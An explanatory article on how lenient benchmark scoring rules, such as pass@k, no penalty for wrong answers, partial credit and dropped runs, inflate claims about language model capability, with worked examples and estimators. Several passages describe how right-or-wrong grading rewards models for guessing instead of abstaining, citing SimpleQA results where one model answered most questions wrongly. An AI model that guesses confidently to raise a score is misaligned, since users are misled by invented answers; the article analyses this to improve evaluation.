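# How lenient scoring rules inflate claims about language model capability

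## How answers become a headline score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring a computer system, with a procedure for running the system on them and a rule for turning its answers into a number. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to repairs of real software. The single published number, usually a percentage, is the headline score. Developers put it in announcements, leaderboards rank models by it, and readers take it to show what a model can do.

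A headline score depends on both the model's answers and the rule used to score them. A lenient rule may count the best of several attempts, not penalize wrong answers, or give credit for unfinished work. None of these is a mistake in itself, but the resulting score can mislead when someone cites it as evidence for a claim that needs a stricter rule.

Scoring is one of several steps that produce a benchmark result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls these steps the "evaluation protocol", which covers which tasks to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, warns that choices at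 every stage can change the final result. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) calls the choice of metric the most crucial part of benchmarking, which may be too strong. Epoch AI's diagram of the process, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, puts the "high impact" labels on the provider that serves the model and on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. Unlike the other choices, the scoring rule can change the score without changing any of the model's answers.

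### Why the same question gets different answers

Counting attempts matters because a language model usually doesn't give the same answer every time. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then makes a weighted random choice among them, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. One different token near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

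At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should repeat exactly, but in practice it doesn't always. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero on two small, older models and got distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Distinct outputs differ in wording but may well contain the same answer. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced new text.

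Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the leftover variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities, which usually makes no difference but can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, locates the remaining variation in these near-ties. It also notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero, so an evaluator can't simply switch the randomness off.

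A model's performance on one question is best thought of as its probability of answering correctly, and one run of a benchmark is a sample from many such probabilities. Consistency is how regularly a model gets the same task right when asked again. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft United States guidance on benchmarking, says that a 70% success rate on a task does not amount to reliable success.

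### From answers to a percentage

When a model answers each question several times, the evaluator has to choose how to turn those attempts into a score. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks the model gets right in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the share on which all k attempts are right. An evaluator can compute all three from the same answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does so with six runs per model on each of 544 questions that most people find easy. Microsoft's documentation page *Scoring Functions* describes pass@k as the answer to "can the agent do this at all?" Pass^k is closer to what a user wants to know before letting the agent do the task unsupervised.

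Two other rules use many attempts but mark only one answer. Consensus@k marks the most frequent of k answers. Best-of-n marks one of n answers, chosen by a selector such as another model or a set of software tests. Both rules measure a larger system than the model alone, since that system includes the extra attempts and any selector.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows how much this choice can change a score. Its *Scoring Metrics* page lists the "reducers" that combine repeated attempts at a question into one mark. Suppose a model gets a question right on two attempts out of five. The default reducer, the mean, gives 0.4. The maximum and pass@5 reducers both give 1, while the pass^5 reducer and the one that takes the most common mark both give 0. Consensus@5 marks the most frequent answer, so it gives 1 if the three wrong answers all differ and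 0 if they are all the same.

The next decision is how to score wrong answers and blanks. Number-right scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under this rule, a program that picks letters at random on a four-option multiple-choice test will average 25%. This is the floor score, the average expected without any knowledge of the material. Abstention (leaving a question blank or replying "I don't know") earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Formula scoring, the traditional remedy in human examinations, subtracts a penalty for wrong answers so that blind guessing gains nothing on average.

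Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the great majority of the popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini scores almost five points higher on accuracy, which treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini's score falls to about −56%, and GPT-5-mini's to about −5%.

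Partial credit means points for an answer or a piece of work that meets some of the requirements. Kelly and colleagues give none, although in 40% of the model-and-question pairs with a wrong answer, the answer they examined was off by one or had a single wrong element. Another evaluator might have given these near misses half a point. For longer tasks, the strict alternative is the full-completion rate, the share of tasks on which the model met every requirement. Inspect supports both approaches. It can record a "partial" verdict worth 0.5, but in its ready-made model grader, partial credit is off unless the evaluator turns it on, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documents.

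A grader also has to decide whether each answer is right. The cheapest method is to compare text, and UK AISI offers loose and strict versions of this. The loosest accepts a response if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, so a model can pass by listing several candidates that include the right one. The strictest requires the whole output to equal the correct answer, so a model fails if it adds a polite sentence. For answers that can take many forms, evaluators use people or, much more often now, another language model.

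Model graders also make mistakes, and checks on them do not always test for leniency. Kelly and colleagues had one model grade every response yes or no, then had a second model review the responses that failed. The second model flagged only 3% of these as possibly correct, which is decent evidence that the grader was not too harsh. The audit left out the responses that passed, so it can't show whether the grader was too generous. Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect responses in mathematics.

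The last choice, which is easy to overlook, is which runs to include in the denominator, the number that the evaluator divides by. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four questions. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect excludes the last two as failures of the measuring equipment and reports 50%, one out of two. It counts refusals, blanks and answers in the wrong format as zero. The principle is sensible, but it is not always clear whether the model or the equipment failed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, a brief spike in memory use under tight limits can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

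How to score refusals is a similar judgement call. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs. The researchers counted these as failures, reasoning that models should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. Their main measure requires 16 correct answers in a row, four on each of four versions of a question. The model scored 63.0% on this measure, and would have scored 67.4% if its refusals had counted as correct.

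### Lenient rules, inflated claims

One scoring rule is more lenient than another if it never gives the same set of answers a lower score and sometimes gives a higher one. Leniency depends only on the rules, whereas inflation also depends on what the score is used to claim. A score is inflated relative to a claim when it is higher than the score the same answers would get under the rule that fits the claim.

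A small example shows both. A model answers each of ten questions twice. It is right both times on four questions, right once on three, and wrong both times on the other three. Of its twenty answers, eleven are right and nine are wrong. Suppose four of the wrong answers are near misses.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@2: right at least once | 7 of 10 questions | 70% |
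| Pass@1 with half credit for near misses | (11 + 2) of 20 points | 65% |
| Pass@1: right in a single attempt | 11 of 20 answers | 55% |
| Pass^2: right both times | 4 of 10 questions | 40% |
| Pass@1 with one point off for each wrong answer | (11 − 9) of 20 points | 10% |

Every figure in the table is correct, and all of them come from the same model answers. The 70% score accurately describes how often the model solves a question within two tries, but it overstates single-attempt accuracy by 15 points and the rate of getting a question right both times by 30. Excluding questions from the denominator can also raise the score. If two of the nine wrong answers were really refusals and the evaluator dropped them, pass@1 would rise to 11 out of 18, or 61%.

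The 10% is on a scale from −100% to 100%, so it does not mean that the model knows a tenth of the material. Pass@1 is also incomplete, because it does not show how right answers are spread across questions. A second model that was right both times on five questions and right once on a sixth would also have eleven right answers and a pass@1 of 55%, but its pass^2 would be 50% and its pass@2 only 60%. The Princeton comment makes the same criticism of accuracy in general, which cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks from run to run. The first kind of agent is easier to use because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

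The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can become very wide as the number of attempts, k, grows. Suppose a model attempts each task exactly ten times and gets a headline score of 90% on pass@10, meaning that it solved 90% of the tasks at least once. Its pass@1 could be anywhere from 9%, if it solved each of those tasks only once, to 90%, if it solved them on every attempt. A reader who sees only the headline score cannot tell where in that range the model falls.

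A strict score can also mislead by coming out too low when someone wants to know the most a model could do, for instance because a person with bad intentions could keep trying until something worked. The International Network treats an evaluation's purpose as the first thing to settle, because it shapes how results are scored and reported. It also says that a precise definition of what the test measures limits the claims its results can support.

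### Who acts on the headline

Few people who rely on a headline score will see the answers behind it. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the United States standards agency NIST expects evaluations to inform decisions about buying and installing AI systems, and it names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. For such a buyer, the difference between scoring rules can determine whether the product is usable. The Princeton researchers observe that an agent with 90% accuracy may do well as an assistant to someone who checks its work but be inadequate for running unattended. Regulators also depend on these numbers. The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

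Of the people who read a score, developers have the most power to change the model it describes. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, as they choose data, architecture and algorithms, and then use evaluations to help decide which models to release. A team that chose between the two SimpleQA models on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, which answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly.

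## The theory of guessing and penalties

Whether a model does better to guess or to leave a question blank depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and number-right scoring has none. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows 40 of the answers and leaves the rest blank scores 40. Someone who knows the same 40 and picks at random on the rest will get 15 more right on average, for a score of 55. The guesser's score varies with luck, falling between 52 and 58 about seven times in ten, but it will usually beat even the score of a person who knows 50 answers and doesn't guess.

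Guessing helps people who know the least the most. If everyone answers every question, someone who knows K of the 100 answers can expect K + (100 − K)/4 points. That adds 25 points for a person who knows nothing and only 5 for a person who knows 80. Number-right scoring therefore raises scores and narrows the gaps between them, so a difference of 40 known answers becomes a difference of 30 points.

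### Formula scoring

Formula scoring is an attempt to take the lucky guesses back out. On a question with m options, a blind guesser is right once in m tries, so each lucky hit comes with m − 1 misses on average. An examiner can't see the lucky hits, which look like any other right answer, but can count the misses. If R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, then W misses point to about W/(m − 1) lucky hits, and the corrected score is

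S = R − W/(m − 1)

The guesser in the example has 45 wrong answers and so scores 55 − 45/3 = 40, the number of answers that person knows. Someone who guesses at all 100 questions should score 25 − 75/3 = 0. Blanks don't change the score, so the person who left 60 questions blank also scores 40.

Penalizing wrong answers is almost as old as the multiple-choice exam. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the true-false version, right minus wrong, to 1920 and the general formula to 1924. It identifies 21 scoring rules in 258 sources. On five-option questions, an examinee who knows half the material and guesses the rest has an expected score of −60% to 92%, depending on the rule.

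The derivation assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly among all the options. In the teaching guide *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, Frary (1988) calls this view simplistic because people often know enough to rule out an option. In Frary's example, an examinee can eliminate one option on each of 15 four-option questions. Guessing among the remaining three gives about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With a third of a point subtracted for each wrong answer, the examinee still gains 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ points on questions whose answers they did not know.

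Better partial knowledge brings a much larger gain. Suppose the person who knows 40 answers can narrow each of the other 60 questions down to two options. About 30 of those guesses will be right, so the number-right score is 70 and the formula score is 70 − 30/3 = 60. The extra 20 points are arguably fair credit for partial knowledge, but the formula score no longer equals the number of answers the person knows. False beliefs lower the score. If the person is sure of a wrong answer on 12 of the 60 and guesses blindly at the remaining 48, they will average 52 right and 48 wrong, for a formula score of 36.

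The formula doesn't remove luck from any one person's score either. Someone who guesses blindly on the 60 questions and gets 20 right instead of 15 scores 60 − 40/3, or about 47. Frary also warns against treating a formula score as what the person would get on a fill-in-the-blank test, since people can recognize answers that they couldn't produce.

When nobody leaves a blank, W is the number of questions minus R, so formula scoring changes the scores but not the ranking. This matters for language models that answer nearly everything. If two models answer every question and get 55% and 50% right, that is evidence that the first knows more, whichever of the two rules the evaluator uses. But the 55% could overstate how much the first model knows by 15 points.

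### The confidence threshold

Examiners can choose other penalties. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is more than a blank earns only when p is greater than the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L). Massengill and Shuford (1966) used this kind of reasoning in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* to derive the appropriate strategies for six scoring procedures.

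| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Average score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

Someone who is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 0 or 1 and abstain when it is 3 or 9. An examiner who wants a threshold of t can set the penalty L to t/(1 − t). The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. The 2026 version in *Nature* gives the correct figure, 3.

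Formula scoring uses L = 1/(m − 1), which gives t = 1/m, the chance that a blind guess is right. A blind guesser therefore breaks even on average, and anyone who can rule out a wrong option gains by answering. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that under formula scoring, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank for a test taker who wants the highest expected score. Deterring informed guesses therefore requires a harsher penalty. With L = 1 on a four-option question, a test taker who can rule out one option is only 33% sure and should leave a blank, while one who can rule out two breaks even.

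Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorsed number-right scoring, which encourages everyone to answer. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, called formula scoring "irrational", and Kanzow and colleagues also recommend number-right scoring. Kalai and colleagues, however, want penalties for language models. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they want different things from a score. Examiners mostly want to compare people fairly, and a penalty makes that harder if timid people leave blanks where bolder people with the same knowledge would answer. Examiners are not concerned with how students handle uncertain answers outside the exam. But if a developer tunes a model towards high scores, guessing can carry over to the answers its users get.

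The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does compared with the benefit of a right answer. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. No single penalty fits both cases, and a model can't infer the evaluator's choice from the question alone. Kalai and colleagues, who give this example, therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. They argue that if the threshold is hidden, no model can be best in general unless it is always correct, whereas a single model could be best at every stated threshold.

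Even with an open rubric, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. If it puts its confidence at 80% on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right, it will answer when L = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong grading

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so an answer with any chance of being right is worth giving. Kalai and colleagues formally observe that if a grader scores every response either 1 or 0, and abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the answerer believes about which answer is correct.

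The proof starts with a finite set of plausible answers, at least one of which would earn the point. The answerer may not know which one, but the answers' probabilities of being right must add up to at least 1. (They can add up to more because a grader may accept several answers.) At least one answer therefore has some chance of scoring, so its expected score is above zero, while abstaining scores exactly zero.

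Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The observation doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, which some benchmarks include on purpose. It also describes the best strategy for getting the highest score, which a given model may not follow. GPT-5-mini, for example, left most of SimpleQA blank, although blank answers earned no credit under the accuracy metric.

The observation applies equally to open-ended questions, which offer no list of options. Their floor score, the score of a system that knows nothing, is close to zero. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being a particular person's birthday, and for most questions the odds are far worse. Guessing can still raise a model's score, because a model that guesses often knows something. Suppose a model knows the answers to 300 of 1,000 open-ended questions, and on another 400 it has a hunch with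 a 20% chance of being right. Answering those 400 raises its accuracy from 30% to 38% and adds 320 wrong answers.

Formula scoring would barely reduce this gain, because its penalty shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. With 365 possible birthdays, a model would lose only 1/364 of a point for a wrong date. SimpleQA is open-ended too, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on it rose from 16.0% to 21.8% when Kalai and colleagues told the model to always make its best guess.

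### Credit for blanks

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving credit for blanks. Under the rule with L = 3, a right answer, a blank and a wrong answer are worth 1, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 3 and 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Neither step changes which choice has the highest average score, so the best strategy is the same whether errors lose 3 points or blanks earn 0.75.

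A penalty of L for a wrong answer is equivalent to a reward of L/(1 + L) for a blank, and this reward equals the confidence threshold. The reward version is therefore easy to explain. If a blank earns 0.75, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure. Formula scoring also has a reward version, which Kanzow and colleagues trace to 1951. Each blank earns 1/m of a point, so the person who knows 40 answers and leaves 60 blanks gets 55, the same as the guesser's average.

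A penalty for wrong answers and an equivalent reward for blanks rank models identically on a given test but produce very different scores. On SimpleQA, replacing the one-point penalty with half a point for each blank raises GPT-5-mini from −5% to 48% and o4-mini from −56% to 22%. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 0% under any penalty, but 50% when blanks earn half a point and 90% when they earn 0.9. A reader who doesn't know about the reward could easily mistake that 90% for knowledge.

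### Correcting accuracy for chance

Some evaluators of language models rescale accuracy so that blind guessing averages 0 and a perfect score is 1. For accuracy a on questions with m options, chance-corrected accuracy is (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m). The test taker with 55% on four-option questions gets (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.40, which is also the formula score divided by the number of questions.

Formula scoring and rescaling are the same calculation when there are no blanks. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand audiovisual art, rescales question by question. On a question with m options, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1/(m − 1), which is the formula-scoring penalty. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, uses the same marks under the name "normalized accuracy". But if the evaluator counts blanks as wrong before rescaling, a blank still scores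 the same as a wrong answer, so guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Chance correction can change a ranking when a leaderboard averages several tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced this correction for a widely used leaderboard, gives an example. Model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But both two-option scores are roughly what random guessing would produce, and after rescaling B leads by about 5 to 2.

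That reversal, with B ahead, holds only if the evaluator counts below-chance scores as zero. B's 40 is below chance and rescales to −20, which would lower its average to −5. Counting the −20 as zero is itself lenient, because good luck on a test still raises the average while bad luck doesn't lower it.

The correction must also use the right number of options. The leaderboard assumed ten for every question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have three to nine. Blind guessing on those questions succeeds more than 10% of the time, so a random guesser still scores slightly above zero after the correction. Correcting each question separately, as *MuseBench* does, avoids the problem.

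### Scoring the confidence itself

An evaluator can ask how likely an answer is to be right and score the stated probability, instead of offering a choice between an answer and a blank. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

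The Brier score, a common scoring rule, gives a model that states probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if its answer is right and p² if it is wrong. Suppose the true chance of being right is 70%. The average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when p equals q, so the average penalty is lowest when the model reports the true chance. This result depends on the squaring. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an honest 70% would have an average penalty of 0.42, and a false claim of certainty only 0.30.

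*Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams in which students assign a probability to every option. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) discusses proper scoring rules for training language models. A standard reward in such training depends only on whether the answer is correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 four-option questions. They were interested in calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A blind guesser who honestly reports 25% averages 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated by their ranking. Its score and that of the top-ranked Claude Opus 4.6 both round to 0.103, however, so this is weak evidence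 that accuracy and calibration come apart among the best models.

Scoring worse than a blind guesser, who averages 0.1875, doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence is inaccurate. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence on every question averages 0.25, which is a worse score even though the model answers more questions correctly. A score well above 0.25 does prove it, because accurate confidence reports can't average more than that except by bad luck. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

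A model could also get a perfect score of 0 on this version of the Brier score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to calibration error, a related measure. One fix is to give a point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. A model that reports its true probability q of being right then scores q² on average, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its true probability.

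Suppose an evaluator scored the same response at every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting it as an answer if the stated confidence was above t and as a blank worth t points otherwise. The average of those scores would be this combined score plus 1, divided by 2. A single penalty tests a model's judgement at only one threshold, whereas a well-calibrated probability lets each user choose how sure the model must be.

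## The theory of repeated attempts and partial credit

With enough attempts, a model that is usually wrong can still get a nearly perfect pass@k. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt has no effect on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all k succeed with probability p^k, so for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. That is the chance of success for someone who can look through a hundred answers, about 95 of them wrong, and recognize a right one. Someone who sees a single answer gets a right one 5% of the time.

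Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because a model that knows nothing can still find the right answer by guessing. Ten blind guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time, since 0.75^10 is about 0.06. A program that tried each option in turn would reach 100% in four attempts.

### Equal averages, different models

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
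| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Guesses blindly among four options | 25% | 94% | 0.0001% |
| Solves every task 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | about 0% |

Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 50% on pass@1. The second model leads by about 50 points on pass@10, which requires at least one success in ten attempts, and trails by about 50 points on pass^10, which requires all ten to succeed. Pass@10 can also reverse a ranking based on pass@1. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks beats the second model by 10 points on pass@1 but trails it by about 40 points on pass@10.

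Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that putting the average success rate into the formulas for pass@k and pass^k generally gives a different result from applying the formulas to each task and then averaging. They describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its true pass@5 is 75%, but using the average rate gives 88%. Its true pass^5 is 8%, but using the average rate gives 0.5%. Using the average rate therefore overstates the benefit of retries and understates how often an agent succeeds consistently.

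### Estimating the scores from a limited number of attempts

An evaluator never knows p and has to estimate pass@k from the attempts the model makes. The obvious method is to run k attempts per task and check whether any is right. This is correct on average, but each task contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead ran 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. If c of n attempts at a task are right, their estimate for that task is

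pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. If c attempts are right, C(n − c, k) counts the groups in which every attempt is wrong. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the share of groups with no right answer, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. With 10 attempts, 3 right answers and k = 5, there are 252 groups, of which 21 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. If there are fewer than k wrong attempts, every group includes a right one and the estimate is 100%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

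The matching estimate for pass^k comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The numerator of pass^k counts the groups of k attempts in which every attempt is right. With 7 right answers out of 10 and k = 5, that is 21 of the 252 possible groups, or 8.3%. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k with the reliability that customer service needs.

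Estimating p as c/n and putting it into the original formulas instead gives a naive estimate that is wrong on average, even when it uses the right success rate for each task. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75% and its true pass^2 is 25%, and the evaluator runs two attempts.

| Right answers in two attempts | How often | Pass@2, group estimate | Pass@2, naive | Pass^2, group estimate | Pass^2, naive |
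|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 75% | 62.5% | 25% | 37.5% |

The error arises in the middle row. The naive formula draws twice from the two recorded attempts, with replacement. A quarter of the time it draws the wrong attempt twice and records a total failure, and a quarter of the time it draws the right attempt twice and records a perfect run, although neither happened. The group estimate never uses an attempt twice in the same group, so a group of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, just as k fresh attempts would. Averaging over all such groups keeps that expected value, which is essentially the proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025).

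Naive pass@k is therefore biased low, and naive pass^k is biased high. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's naive pass@k can appear to improve only because the evaluator ran more attempts. The incentive is worse for pass^k, because running fewer attempts inflates the score. With one attempt per task, c/n is either 0 or 1, and raising it to any power changes nothing. A model that solves every task half the time would then get a naive pass^10 of about 50%, when its true pass^10 is 0.1%.

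The group estimates need at least k attempts per task, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that with fewer, no estimate of pass@k is correct on average for every p. An evaluator who wants to estimate pass^60 from ten attempts has to make assumptions. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) assume that tasks' success probabilities follow a smooth distribution, fit that distribution to the results on all the tasks together, and calculate the score from it. They checked this method against 80 attempts per task on 104 model-benchmark combinations. With ten attempts per task, the naive estimate of pass^60 was off by 12 points on average and the fitted estimate by 5. They still recommend the group estimates when there are enough attempts.

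### When attempts are not independent

All of this assumes that attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, for agents that act on files or databases, this holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent deletes a customer's order on its first attempt, the second attempt is a different task.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together because they share a condition that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent always succeeds when a search tool is working, and the tool is down in one session out of five. An evaluator who runs all five attempts at a task in the same session will find both pass@5 and pass^5 near 80%. Treating the attempts as independent would give 99.97% and 33%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k under a shared condition is never lower than the independent formula gives, and recommends inspecting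 the runs when the gap is large. In this example, the chance of completing five jobs is 80% if they are all done in one session, but 33% if they are done on different days.

Dropping unusable results can inflate pass^k in particular, because one unusable result may remove a whole case. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning over patient records, calculates pass^k only on cases where every attempt produced a gradeable verdict. If a model is always right on 60 out of 100 cases and fails at least once to give a usable verdict on 20 others, this rule gives 60/80, or 75%. Counting an unusable verdict as a failure gives 60%.

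### Submitting one answer

Consensus@k and best-of-n also use many attempts, but they end with one answer, as a deployed system must. Pass@k omits this selection step. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a system would get if an oracle that already knew the tests picked the best of k samples.

The effect of voting over repeated attempts depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%. When the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with a much smaller share of the votes. For a model that solves each task half the time and never makes the same mistake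 twice, consensus@10 is about 99%.

Voting does not help a model that is only guessing, though. Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on consensus@10, the same as a single guess, but 94% on pass@10. Likewise, if the model with a 5% chance of success per attempt gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote of 100 attempts will almost never select the right answer. Agreement among attempts is not in itself evidence of correctness, and *CliniCARE-Bench* separates cases where all attempts agree on the right verdict from those where all agree on a wrong one. Voting also requires answers that can match, which rules out most essays and programs.

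A best-of-n score depends on the selector, the method that picks one of the n samples to submit. If the selector finds a right answer in a fraction s of the cases where one exists, best-of-n equals s times pass@n, the share of problems with at least one right sample. Only a perfect selector reaches pass@n. Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, solved 37.7% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample each. Chen and colleagues got 77.5% with 100 samples per problem when they used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them. They got 44.5% when they submitted the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which is about a sixth of the gain they got with the tests. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

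How close users can get to the ceiling depends on what they can check. A programmer with a complete set of tests can run a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes, so pass@100 fairly measures what the programmer can achieve, ignoring cost. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't test the answers this way.

### Partial credit

The arithmetic of pass^k also applies to a single attempt at a task with several requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. If each requirement earns a tenth of the marks, the agent averages 90%, but it meets all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An evaluator who passes any attempt that meets at least eight requirements would report a 93% pass rate. To complete 90% of such tasks fully, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

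Longer tasks widen the gap. With 50 requirements, the partial-credit average is still 90%, but the agent completes only about one task in 200.

Real failures are rarely independent, and an average of 90% is compatible with almost any full-completion rate up to 90%.

| Pattern of failures across ten requirements | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| One task in ten fails on everything | 90% | 90% |
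| Half the tasks are easy (98% per requirement), half are hard (82%) | 90% | 48% |
| Failures are independent | 90% | 35% |
| Every task fails on exactly one requirement | 90% | 0% |

The gap narrows when failures cluster in the same tasks, because some tasks are harder than others or because one early mistake, such as failing to log in, ruins everything after it. The last row describes an agent that always leaves something out, perhaps because it runs out of time. Its work may still be valuable to a person who can finish it, but nobody could use it as delivered.

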